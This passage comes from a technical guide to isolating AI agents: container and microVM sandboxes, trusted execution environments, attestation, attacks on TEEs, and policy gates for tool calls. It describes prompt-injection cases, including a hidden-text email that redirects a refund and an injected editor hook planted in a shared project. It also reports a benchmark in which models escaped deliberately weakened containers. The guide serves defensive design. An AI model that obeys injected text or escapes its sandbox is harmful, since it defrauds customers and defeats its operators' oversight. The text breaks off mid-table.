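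A script that exploits a flaw in the Sentry gains control of a process on the host. But a seccomp filter limits that process to 84 system calls, by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count, so the attacker would then need a flaw in one of those calls. gVisor also implements most of its kernel interface in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors.

The separation is incomplete because gVisor must leave some system calls to the host's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below that of a full virtual machine for this reason. Sandboxes that start from the same container image may also share the host's copies of the image's files. A script that times its own reads might learn which of those files another sandbox has used.

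### A kernel for each workload

A virtual machine has virtual hardware and its own kernel, called the *guest kernel*. The processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host, called a *virtual machine monitor*, provides the virtual disk and network. Firecracker is a monitor that Amazon built for Lambda, a service that runs many customers' code on the same machines. Firecracker runs *microVMs*, small virtual machines that start quickly.

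When a script in a microVM opens an attachment, the guest kernel handles the system call and reads the file from the virtual disk. Firecracker only has to read blocks of data from a disk image on the host. A script that exploits the guest kernel gains control of the microVM but not the host. To reach a broker on the host, the attacker would also need a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

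Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, an older general-purpose monitor. Firecracker leaves out most of the devices QEMU can emulate. An attacker who took over Firecracker would still be inside a restricted process, which could make only 24 system calls in 2020. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 55 in the version they tested in 2026, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same filter.

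Kata Containers runs each container in its own virtual machine and supports several virtual machine monitors, including QEMU. Developers can keep using their usual container images and tools.

Moore and Zenla (2025) object in *Goldilocks Isolation* that KVM is part of Linux, so the whole host kernel remains in the trusted computing base. This is correct, but a script in a microVM can reach much less of that kernel than a script in a container.

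### Start-up time, speed and memory

Moore and Zenla ran all four systems on one machine. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product.

| System | Time to start a container | Speed in a prime-number test (events per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 572 ms | 368 |
| gVisor | 684 ms | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms | 184 |

Moore and Zenla's start-up time for Firecracker is about 19 times the 125 milliseconds that Agache and colleagues give as its upper limit. Moore and Zenla measured the whole process of starting a container in the microVM, while Agache and colleagues measured only the boot, from launching Firecracker to starting the first program in the guest. Agache and colleagues also used no network connection and a stripped-down kernel. In their tests, Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start.

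The shop can hide the delay by keeping spare microVMs ready. The number of spares it needs, on average, is the number it uses per second times the seconds each takes to create. At eight a second, it needs one spare if creation takes 125 milliseconds, but about 19 if it takes 2.4 seconds. An agent that opens an attachment every ten seconds needs only one spare in either case. The shop should discard each microVM after one customer's attachments, because a malicious script could otherwise stay there and read the next customer's files.

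In the prime-number test, gVisor and Kata were as fast as Docker. Firecracker ran at half that speed, probably because the software that launched its containers used the four assigned processors inefficiently. gVisor is slower when a program makes many system calls. A simple web server took 220 milliseconds to complete a benchmark with gVisor, compared with 15 milliseconds with Docker.

This overhead may not matter much for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads were about 20% to 40% slower, which would be more noticeable for a coding agent that compiles large projects.

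Firecracker itself used about 3 MB of memory per microVM in Agache and colleagues' tests, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. The guest kernel and programs use additional memory, which the owner assigns to the microVM.

#### What runs in each

gVisor rejects some system calls, such as one that sets up a faster method of reading and writing data, so programs that depend on them may fail. Firecracker runs an ordinary Linux kernel. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in it, except programs with special hardware requirements. It can't run Windows without significant changes.

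Firecracker also needs the processor's virtualization features. Most rented cloud servers are virtual machines, and not all of them can use these features. According to Moore and Zenla, renting a whole physical machine from Amazon costs over $4 an hour, while the smallest virtual machine costs less than a cent an hour. gVisor and ordinary containers can run on either kind of machine.

A developer whose agent runs dozens of short commands a minute may not want to wait for any of these systems. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead restricts each command with Landlock and seccomp. On the authors' machine, a small test command took about 6 milliseconds in total with Sandlock and 44 times as long with Docker. Sandlock's restrictions worked as intended in all ten checks, but these checks tested ordinary rule violations, not attacks on the kernel. Commands run with Sandlock share the host's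 kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers.

### How much of the host stays exposed

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandbox products for AI agents on one machine. The table shows three of them: Daytona (which uses containers), gVisor, and E2B (which uses Firecracker).

| Measurement | Daytona | gVisor | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different system calls made to the host during a small Python job | 62 | 41 | 13 |
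| System calls that the seccomp filter allows | No filter | 84 | 55 |
| Checks that revealed details of the host, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Kernel features used in past attacks that a script can reach, out of 14 | 11 | 5 | 7 |

Daytona's results are worse than an ordinary Docker container's would be, because it runs containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's default filter. It exposed host details, including the processor model and disk serial numbers, that could help an attacker identify the machine but are not credentials.

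The numbers for gVisor and Firecracker in the last row aren't directly comparable, although gVisor's looks better. In a microVM, the script normally reaches these features in the guest kernel, so a successful attack usually takes over only the microVM.

The other two products, Arrakis and microsandbox, also use microVMs, but have weaknesses that E2B doesn't. Programs in Arrakis's microVMs could use KVM, which gives an attacker another complicated interface to probe. Microsandbox's monitor had no seccomp filter. But E2B's default Firecracker version for self-hosting had not changed for 399 days.

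An older comparison, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021), found less benefit from virtual machines. It measured how much of the host kernel's code each system used, and by this measure Kata was no more secure than ordinary containers. However, Agache and colleagues cite earlier research in which virtual machines called fewer of the host kernel's functions.

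Neither result shows how well these systems resist an attack, because an attacker can choose to reach code that the system doesn't use during ordinary work. A script in a container can call rarely used parts of the host kernel directly, unless the filter blocks them. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs are in frequently used code, which in their experience is mostly the same code that monitors use.

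### Keeping the key outside

If the payments key is in the sandbox that opens attachments, a malicious script can read it without attacking the kernel, so gVisor or a microVM would not stop it. The first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents had this weakness.

The broker therefore has to run outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs each of an agent's jobs in its own Firecracker microVM and keeps the credentials on the host. The microVM communicates with the host over *vsock*, a direct connection between the two, and the host controls which channels are available. An attacker who controls everything in the microVM, including its kernel, still can't copy a key from the host without exploiting another flaw.

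The attacker can still misuse the key through any channel that leads to the broker. If the shop ran its whole agent in one microVM, an attacker could use a malicious attachment to request refunds the same way the harness does. The sandbox that opens attachments should therefore have no channel to the broker, and the harness should run outside that sandbox.

### Outbound connections

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, lists three mandatory controls: restricting outbound connections, blocking writes outside the agent's working folder, and blocking changes to configuration files anywhere. Restricting outbound connections can stop a script from sending out valuable data it has copied. The guidance draws on NVIDIA's red team experience and doesn't measure how many attacks each control stops.

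Unrestricted network connections let a script send files to an attacker or give the attacker remote control of the sandbox. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their tests had reached other organizations' systems. NVIDIA recommends a short list of permitted destinations, with a person approving any other connection each time. Approving a type of connection once for all future use is not enough.

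The operating system or an outside proxy has to enforce the list. A harness can check a command before running it, but it can't monitor what the command does once it starts. An apparently harmless test program could start a second program that contacts the attacker.

How well the list works depends on what it can distinguish:

- A rule for a port, such as Landlock's, doesn't restrict the server.
- A rule for a network address is narrower, but many websites can share one address, including a site that the attacker controls.
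- A rule for a host name separates those sites, but not different accounts on the same site. A coding agent that can reach GitHub may be able to upload files to the attacker's repository.
- A rule for the method and path can limit the agent to one repository, if the path identifies it.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can filter HTTP requests by method and path. To do this on encrypted connections, it has to decrypt the traffic, which requires the sandboxed program to trust an extra certificate. Without that certificate, Sandlock can only check where an encrypted connection is going. It looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, so an attacker can't later redirect the name to a different address.

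DNS lookups can also leak data. A script can put a stolen password in a domain name and look it up, and the lookup may reach a server the attacker runs. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted DNS servers. Those servers should also refuse names outside the permitted list, because an ordinary DNS server would pass the lookup on.

The shop can avoid most of these problems because the sandbox that opens attachments doesn't need a network connection. The harness can copy the file in and read the result. That result can still contain an injected instruction or another customer's data, and the agent could include either in an email.

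### Files that cross the boundary

Many developers *mount* a folder from the host, making it available inside the sandbox, instead of copying files in. The sandbox then doesn't protect anything in that folder. If a developer mounts her whole home folder so that a coding agent can work on one project, the agent's code can also read her SSH keys and saved logins. NVIDIA recommends blocking both reads and writes outside the working folder.

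Firecracker gives a microVM a virtual disk instead of a shared folder, partly because file systems contain a lot of complicated code that an attacker might exploit. This protects the host's kernel, but a copy of the developer's home folder on that disk would still expose the same keys.

#### Files that later run outside

A file written in a sandbox can also cause harm when a program outside the sandbox uses it. Suppose a coding agent works in a microVM on a project folder that it shares with the developer's laptop. The agent reads a stranger's bug report and follows an injected instruction to add a *hook* (a command that a program runs automatically at certain times) to a settings file. When the developer next opens the project, her editor runs the command on the laptop under her account, and the command copies her GitHub token. The attacker only wrote the text of a bug report, but can now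 run code outside the sandbox without exploiting a flaw in either kernel.

NVIDIA's rule on configuration files addresses this attack by barring the agent from changing files that define hooks or start local tool servers, even in its working folder and even with the user's approval. Only the user should edit these files, by hand, because the hooks and servers often run outside the sandbox. A malicious hook in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project.

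The rule against writing outside the working folder protects files such as the terminal's startup file, whose commands run whenever the developer opens a terminal. It also protects Git's personal settings file, where an attacker could change a web address to redirect private code or a password to themselves.

These rules can't cover everything a coding agent writes, because it writes code for somebody to run. A malicious test script looks like any other file in the project. The developer can run the tests in the sandbox too, or review the changes before running the tests outside it. Sandlock can hold a command's file changes until the program that started the command accepts or discards them, and *Tracekit Box* describes deciding separately on each file that leaves its microVM.

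Review only helps if someone notices the harmful change. NVIDIA warns that people who receive frequent approval requests may start approving them without reading them. It recommends automatically blocking changes to known sensitive files and asking for approval only in unusual cases. The shop can handle attachments more simply by accepting only plain text or an image of a fixed type from the sandbox and never running either as a program.

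### Can models escape from containers?

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute created SandboxEscapeBench to test whether AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in their own containers (*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). Each of its 18 tasks has a known weakness that the team added deliberately, such as a dangerous setting or an outdated kernel. The agent succeeds if it reads a particular file outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

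Experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 and estimated that a security professional would need less than 30 minutes for a task at level 1 or 2. Each model had five attempts at each task. The original tests allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt (here a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes).

The strongest models did well on the easiest tasks, which mostly involved careless settings. At difficulty 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts (95% confidence interval: 26% to 56%). Neither succeeded at difficulty 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about $1 each, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

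The revised paper adds results for newer models, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The benchmark is now *saturated*: it has no unsolved tasks left to distinguish a stronger model. Mythos Preview failed 14 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had crashed, which the team attributes to the model's attacks. In a real deployment, a crash would stop the agent and might alert the owner.

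The new token limit is 40 times the old one, and success rates in the original tests rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the improvement doesn't come only from better models. Solving a task once in five attempts is also a lower standard than the average success rate the team reported for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

These results don't show how often a model could escape from a patched, correctly configured sandbox. Every task contained a documented weakness, so the models never had to discover a new kind of flaw. The testers told them to escape, gave them administrator rights inside the container in most tasks, and had no monitoring that might have stopped them. The tests didn't cover escapes from virtual machines.

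The results are still relevant to real agents, because people make these configuration mistakes and delay updates. Marchand and colleagues made some mistakes themselves while developing the benchmark. Models found four unintended ways to reach the file, two of which used default login credentials for the surrounding virtual machine.

Marchand and colleagues recommend against relying on Docker alone. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine as a minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions. This setup protects the host from the agent's code, but it doesn't protect a broker in an ordinary virtual machine from whoever controls the host.

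## Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the code inside it from the host, whereas a microVM protects the host from the code inside. If the shop's broker ran in an ordinary virtual machine, the cloud company could search the broker's memory for the payments key. In a TEE, the processor encrypts that memory or blocks the host from reading it.

The host still starts the TEE, gives it processor time and carries its network traffic, so it can shut the broker down at any time. It can also see when the broker contacts the payments service, which may reveal roughly how many refunds the shop makes.

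### What each type encloses

An Intel SGX *enclave* isolates part of one program, such as the functions that handle a key. A *confidential virtual machine* is isolated as a whole, including its kernel. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA provide these machines, which Arm calls *realms*. AWS Nitro Enclaves are small virtual machines that Amazon's hypervisor splits off from a customer's ordinary one.

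| TEE | What it encloses | What the owner must trust besides the code inside | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The processor and a few enclaves that Intel supplies | The rest of the program, the kernel and the hypervisor |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The processor and the Intel module that manages protected machines | The host's hypervisor and administrators |
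| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor and the firmware of its built-in security processor | The host's hypervisor and administrators |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The processor and two pieces of firmware | The host's hypervisor and administrators |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine with no permanent storage or network connection | Amazon's hypervisor and server hardware | The customer's ordinary virtual machine and its administrators |

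In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) estimate that Arm CCA removes a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines of code from the trusted computing base and relies instead on a firmware component of about 27,000. But the owner must also trust the kernel inside the realm, which is usually Linux and much larger than either. SGX avoids this because an enclave has no kernel of its own. Forough and colleagues consider SGX a good fit for credentials and other small, valuable parts of an agent, but awkward for a whole agent because its protected memory is limited and entering and leaving an enclave takes time.

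Nitro Enclaves leave Amazon in the trusted computing base. Amazon designed the system so that its staff can't read customers' memory, but the owner relies on Amazon's hypervisor to enforce that. The enclaves suit an organization that trusts Amazon and wants to keep the key from its own administrators, or from an attacker who has taken over the virtual machine that runs the harness.

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory these TEEs don't protect by themselves. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode that can extend the protection, and Forough and colleagues cite tests in which it reduced throughput by 4% to 8%. A company may need this mode to protect secret prompts or model weights, but it isn't needed for the payments key as long as the key stays in a broker and never enters the model's context.

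### How a key gets into a TEE

The shop can't put the payments key in the broker's disk image, because the cloud company could read it there. The TEE has to start without secrets, and the shop has to send the key afterwards. First the shop needs evidence that the recipient is its own broker in a real TEE, rather than an altered copy in an ordinary virtual machine. *Remote attestation* provides this evidence:

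1. The shop builds the broker's image and calculates its *measurement*, a hash of the code and settings that will be in memory at the start.
2. The cloud company starts the image in a TEE, and the processor or its firmware calculates the measurement independently.
3. A key server that the shop trusts sends the broker a nonce. The broker creates a pair of keys and requests a report that includes the nonce and a hash of its public key.
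4. The TEE's trusted hardware or firmware signs the report, which also includes the measurement and the firmware version. The signature leads back to a certificate from the chip's maker.
5. The key server checks the signature, the nonce and the firmware version, and compares the measurement with the shop's list of approved versions. It also checks that debugging is off, because a debugging mode can let the host read the memory.
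6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the payments key with the broker's public key and sends it. Only the broker can decrypt it.

The nonce prevents the cloud company from presenting an old report. The hash of the public key prevents it from forwarding the broker's genuine report with a different public key and then decrypting the payments key itself.

The measurement in step 2 covers only what is in memory when the TEE starts. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) extends it to software that loads later. The paper's system, Omega, runs agents in a confidential virtual machine and uses a software version of a TPM to measure each main component as it loads. Startup continues only if the result matches a stored value. In the paper's tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, but later requests can reuse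 most of this work.

The key server is also part of the trusted computing base. Every update to the broker changes its measurement, so someone at the shop has to add the new value to the list of approved measurements. Anyone who can edit that list can have the key sent to a program of their choice. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's key service can replace the shop's server and check the measurement before decrypting anything. This is convenient, but Amazon is then checking a report that its own system signed.

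Attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't establish whether that code is sound. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training will pass attestation, and so will a broker with a mistake in its refund rules. The broker also has to open its encrypted connection to the payments service from inside the TEE. If a proxy outside the TEE decrypted the traffic, the cloud company could read the key at the proxy.

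### One boundary around planner and key

Forough and colleagues' survey includes a diagram of a single agent in a TEE. One boundary encloses the agent's core (including the language model), memory, credentials and tool-call checks. External tools and storage are outside it. The diagram is an illustration rather than a recommended design, but an owner who moves an existing agent into a confidential virtual machine will get a similar layout, because all the enclosed parts move together.

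This keeps the key from the cloud company but adds no protection against the planner, because everything inside the boundary is equally trusted. An attacker inside can reach the key in the same ways as on an ordinary machine. Forough and colleagues acknowledge that a TEE doesn't by itself stop an injected agent from leaking data through its outputs or tool calls.

A hostile cloud operator can also attack through text. It can't read the agent's memory, but it may be able to edit an unprotected document that the agent will read later. It could also email the shop a false complaint, as any customer could.

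*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls the language model an "untrusted code generator" but lists its weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, along with tool brokers and secret storage. The model should be left out of the trusted base to prevent disclosure of the payments key, so the base's boundary should run between the model and the broker.

The shop can run the broker and the planner in separate TEEs and have the key server send the payments key only to a TEE whose measurement matches the broker's. The planner has only a placeholder for the key. Before the broker accepts any requests, it checks the planner's attestation report and opens an encrypted channel to the planner, so the cloud company can't impersonate the planner. Even an attacker with an administrator account in the planner's virtual machine can't read the broker's memory, because the broker's TEE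 blocks access by outside software, including the planner's kernel. The shop could save money by running only the broker in a TEE.

| Arrangement | Injected text | Administrator account in the planner's machine | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and broker in one TEE | Can misuse the key, and copy it if a tool can read it | Can copy and misuse the key | Can do neither directly |
| Broker in a TEE, planner in an ordinary virtual machine | Can misuse the key | Can misuse the key | Can misuse the key |
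| Planner and broker in separate TEEs | Can misuse the key | Can misuse the key | Can do neither directly |

The table assumes that the TEEs work as designed and that the broker has no exploitable bugs. The false television complaint still works in all three arrangements.

To enforce a daily refund limit, the broker also needs a reliable record of earlier refunds. Suppose the limit is $2,000 and the broker saves the running total on the cloud company's disk. Even if the file is encrypted, the company could restore that morning's copy and restart the broker, which would then allow another $2,000. Omega protects an agent's saved memory from this kind of *rollback* by numbering each entry with a counter that the host can't lower. The shop could avoid the problem by having the payments service enforce the limit.

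### AgenTEE's separate realms

AgenTEE, a design for phones and other personal devices, puts the harness, the model and third-party applications in separate realms. Each provider first loads a public image that contains no secrets. The realm then connects to the provider and sends its attestation report, and the provider sends its model weights, prompts or code only after checking the report. An application can keep its API keys in its own realm, where the harness can't read them. After checking each other's reports, realms exchange messages through shared memory that the device's operating system can't access.

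This is similar to IsolateGPT's separate processes, except that hardware enforces the boundary instead of the kernel. But Abdollahi and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies stealing from one another. In their threat model, users trust their own devices, but the providers of the model, the agent and the applications don't trust each other or the device's operating system. An application's realm would also keep the application's keys from a prompt-injected agent, but the application would still have to decide whether to carry out the agent's requests.

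The evaluation measured only speed. Abdollahi and colleagues note that no commercial hardware with Arm CCA was available, so they used a prototype of Arm CCA on an inexpensive circuit board. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models, and compared the realms with ordinary processes and ordinary virtual machines.

Using realms increased the total time by at most 5.14% compared with processes and 2.52% compared with virtual machines. In the test with the largest increase, a chatbot query took 98.25 seconds instead of 93.45. These are medians of nine queries on a slow board, and the prototype can't be used to predict exactly how fast commercial hardware will be.

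Only the agent and the model had realms in these tests, so the results don't include a tool call to an application that holds a key. Such a call would probably add little time. In three of the four tests with realms, the total time was at most 0.03 seconds longer than the model's running time, which suggests that passing messages between realms is fast.

### Omega's three privilege levels

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine would be expensive in the cloud. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, compared with about 6.5 for an ordinary one, and AMD's processors support only about 500 confidential virtual machines at once on each server. Omega therefore puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Its design separates the agents from the software that controls them by using a feature of SEV-SNP that divides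 the machine into privilege levels. The processor enforces which parts of memory each level can access.

- The highest level has a small monitor that measures the other software and sets the memory permissions.
- The middle level manages the agents and their access to storage, the GPU and the network. It also enforces the owner's policy.
- The lowest level runs the agents and the model.

An agent has no direct network access. To call a tool, it sends a message to the middle level, which checks the message against the policy and then forwards or refuses it. The shop could keep its payments key at the middle level and attach it to a message after the check. This would separate the key from the planner within a single confidential virtual machine, but a flaw in the middle level could expose the key to every agent in that machine.

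Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second. Each step of the agents' work took 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, partly because neither of those setups used the GPU's confidential mode.

The prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested didn't include the three-level isolation. They separately measured how long it takes to switch between levels and estimated that switching would add at most 0.03% to the total time. That estimate is plausible, but the tests give no evidence of how well the boundary withstands an attack.

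#### The MCPSecBench results

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's policies with a modified version of MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They wrote their own attacks for five scenarios, each with 20 user requests, and a policy to stop each kind of attack. In one scenario, a user asked to see some API keys, and the attack injected an instruction to email the file containing them to an attacker. The simulated tools reported whether the agent had called them harmfully.

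Between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded in each scenario without the policies, and none succeeded with them. In one scenario, this result depended on a person refusing to confirm a harmful action, such as transferring too much money.

Injections still made the agent less accurate when the policies were on. With the largest of the three models tested, the agent made the right tool call for 99% of requests when there was no attack. Under attack, the figure was 71% without the policies and 81% with them. With the smallest model, it fell from 76% to 27% under attack, even with the policies on. An attacker could therefore still stop the agent from doing much of the shop's work.

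These results provide little evidence about the TEE, because the same policies could have blocked the same calls from an ordinary process outside the agent. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the same people wrote both the attacks and the policies. In the email scenario, the agent could still read the API keys, and the policy only limited where it could send them. A credential broker would have kept the keys away from the agent.

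Bodea and colleagues left tool-server impersonation out of their tests because Omega's design already prevents it. Their results therefore aren't evidence that tool servers without attestation are easy to impersonate, although Forough and colleagues describe the benchmark as showing this.

### What the host can infer

A *side channel* reveals information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. The host is well placed to observe both because it manages the TEE's memory and processor time. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that lets a host trace the memory use of an Intel TDX virtual machine in fine detail, and AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar tool for SEV-SNP. AMD considers the techniques in both already known and outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent.

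AMD recommends constant-time algorithms, which take the same time and use memory in the same way whatever the secret is. This advice matters most for private keys, such as those that bind a token to its holder, because signing involves calculations that depend on the key. A broker mostly copies an API key into a request, which probably reveals less. The model can also leak information through patterns in how it generates text. According to Forough and colleagues, nobody has systematically studied this leakage for language models in TEEs.

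### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices for the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the third attack, TEE.fail, reports that its device cost less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000.

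| Attack | What it obtained | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Secrets from Intel SGX, potentially including the keys that sign attestation reports | Physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | The ability to read and change protected memory in SGX, and a way past SEV-SNP's protection | Physical access to a DDR4 server and administrator rights on it |
| TEE.fail | A key that can authorize false SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory and control of its operating system |

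TEE.fail matters most for releasing keys. Suppose a dishonest cloud operator buys one server, extracts its attestation key and then runs the shop's broker outside a TEE. The operator can sign a false report that the broker is in a genuine TEE, and the shop's key server will send the payments key. The operator never has to attach a device to the server that the shop uses. Chuang and colleagues extracted their Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so checking the firmware version wouldn't have helped. They could also present a report from another computer's NVIDIA GPU as their own.

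They also took a private key directly from an SGX enclave in Secret, a blockchain system, and used it to obtain a master key that many machines share. A shop that gave the same payments key to brokers in several locations would have a similar weakness, because an attacker could attack the least guarded machine.

#### Vendor replies and possible fixes

The chip makers replied that their server TEEs don't promise protection from physical attacks. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel declined to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said it planned no fixes, both in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to concern Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

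Intel suggested a memory integrity feature as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but the feature requires a newer processor than those in the DDR4 servers the researchers attacked. SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM.

TEE.fail and Battering RAM both depend on how server processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeated values without the encryption key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the result on every write. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave this up to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

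Until new hardware is available, the shop's key server can release the key only to particular processors in guarded data centres. It rejects reports from other machines, so an attestation key extracted from one of them is useless. Intel says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. The shop then has to trust the cloud company to guard those machines, but the TEE can still keep out remote attackers and ordinary administrators.

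The assumption that nobody will tamper with the hardware is harder to justify for AgenTEE, which excludes physical attacks from its threat model but would run on users' own devices. None of the three attacks targeted Arm CCA, so it isn't clear whether they would work against it.

### Software attacks on AMD's TEE

Several attacks reported in 2026 need no physical access, so a TEE is supposed to stop them. In StackWarp, for example, a malicious hypervisor corrupts the *stack pointer* inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. A program uses this value to keep track of its working memory. AMD reports in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* that it has released mitigations. One of the StackWarp researchers also advises temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements (The Hacker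 News, 2026).

The Fabricked attack gives a malicious host full access to an SEV-SNP virtual machine's memory, so the host could copy the payments key or change the broker's rules. The host can also forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers said the attack works every time, without running any code inside the victim's machine.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could probably sign reports for firmware versions that the chip isn't running, so requiring the latest version might not protect the shop. The key server can refuse all reports from Milan processors.

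AMD has also fixed at least one flaw that it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes how an attacker with physical access could run code on the chip's security processor. AMD released firmware updates for this flaw in December 2025 as an extra precaution. Such updates help the shop only if the cloud company installs them, which the shop can require by having its key server reject reports from older firmware.

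## Checking each tool call outside the model

Suppose a broker holds the shop's payments key, and no script, administrator or cloud company can read the key. A man emails to complain about a late delivery. Below his signature, in white text, he adds that the customer on order 2047 has changed cards and that the agent should send her $300 refund to the new card, which is really his. If the model follows the note, it calls the refund tool with a real order number, a permitted amount and the wrong card. The broker checks the host, method and path, finds them correct, and attaches the key.

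A policy gate between the harness and the broker can stop this refund because the gate's rules cover what the call would do. The gate can allow a call, refuse it or *escalate* it, which means holding it until a person decides.

### One refund rule in full

The gate receives the tool's name and arguments from the harness. The model wrote these, so an attacker may have influenced them. The gate therefore needs other facts from sources that the model can't change. The mail system identifies the customer, the shop's database supplies the order details, and the gate keeps its own count of recent refunds.

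When the support agent asks to refund an amount on an order to a card, the gate goes through these lines and stops at the first one that applies:

1. Refuse if the order doesn't belong to the customer whose email opened this session.
2. Refuse if the card isn't the one that paid for the order.
3. Refuse if the amount isn't above zero, or if all refunds on this order, including this one, would exceed the price paid.
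4. Refuse if the agent has already made 20 refunds in the last 60 minutes.
5. Escalate if all refunds on this order, including this one, would exceed $50.
6. Otherwise, allow the refund.

The gate also refuses any tool call that no rule covers.

The $40 refund for the broken kettle reaches line 6 and goes through. The $300 refund fails at line 1. If the man forges the other customer's email address, it fails at line 2 instead. The $480 television refund reaches line 5, so a member of staff has to look at it. But a customer who falsely claims that a $40 kettle is broken still gets the money, because the gate can't check the kettle.

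The gate also has to be on every path to the key. If the broker accepted requests directly from the harness, an attacker running code there could skip the gate. The broker should therefore accept refund requests only from the gate.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose an attacker controls every refund call the agent makes. If *a* is the largest refund allowed, *r* is the number of refunds per hour and *t* is the number of hours until somebody notices, the loss is at most *a* × *r* × *t*.

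| | Largest refund | Refunds per hour | Hours to detection | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | $500 | 100 | 3 | $150,000 |
| With the gate | $50 | 20 | 3 | $3,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the shop can do the same calculation with its own. The result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

The calculation uses a detection time of three hours in both cases, but small refunds are harder to notice. At $1,000 an hour, the loss would reach $150,000 after 150 hours, or a little over six days. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the refunds after two hours each day.

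The $3,000 figure also assumes that staff reject every false refund above $50. If they approved them all, the attacker could get 20 refunds of $500 an hour, or $30,000 in three hours. If the gate reset its count at the start of each clock hour, three hours could overlap four clock hours, which would allow 80 refunds of $50, or $4,000.

The calculation leaves out some harms. The agent might email one customer's address to another customer, which costs no refund money. An attacker could also use up the 20 refunds allowed each hour, so that honest customers get none.

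### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

*Separation of duties* is an old accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it to an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planner drafts an action, and a gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor rechecks the approval before carrying out the action. An auditor later reviews the log for anything unresolved. The agent can't write to the gate, the gate's rules or the log.

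The agent can submit an ordinary command or a *structured intent*, a record that contains full file paths, typed arguments and an operation from a fixed list. Intents are easier to check because the same action, such as deleting a file, can be written as many different commands.

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form. The others tamper with approvals or break part of the system, such as the policy file. The table covers the ordinary tasks and the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

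| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
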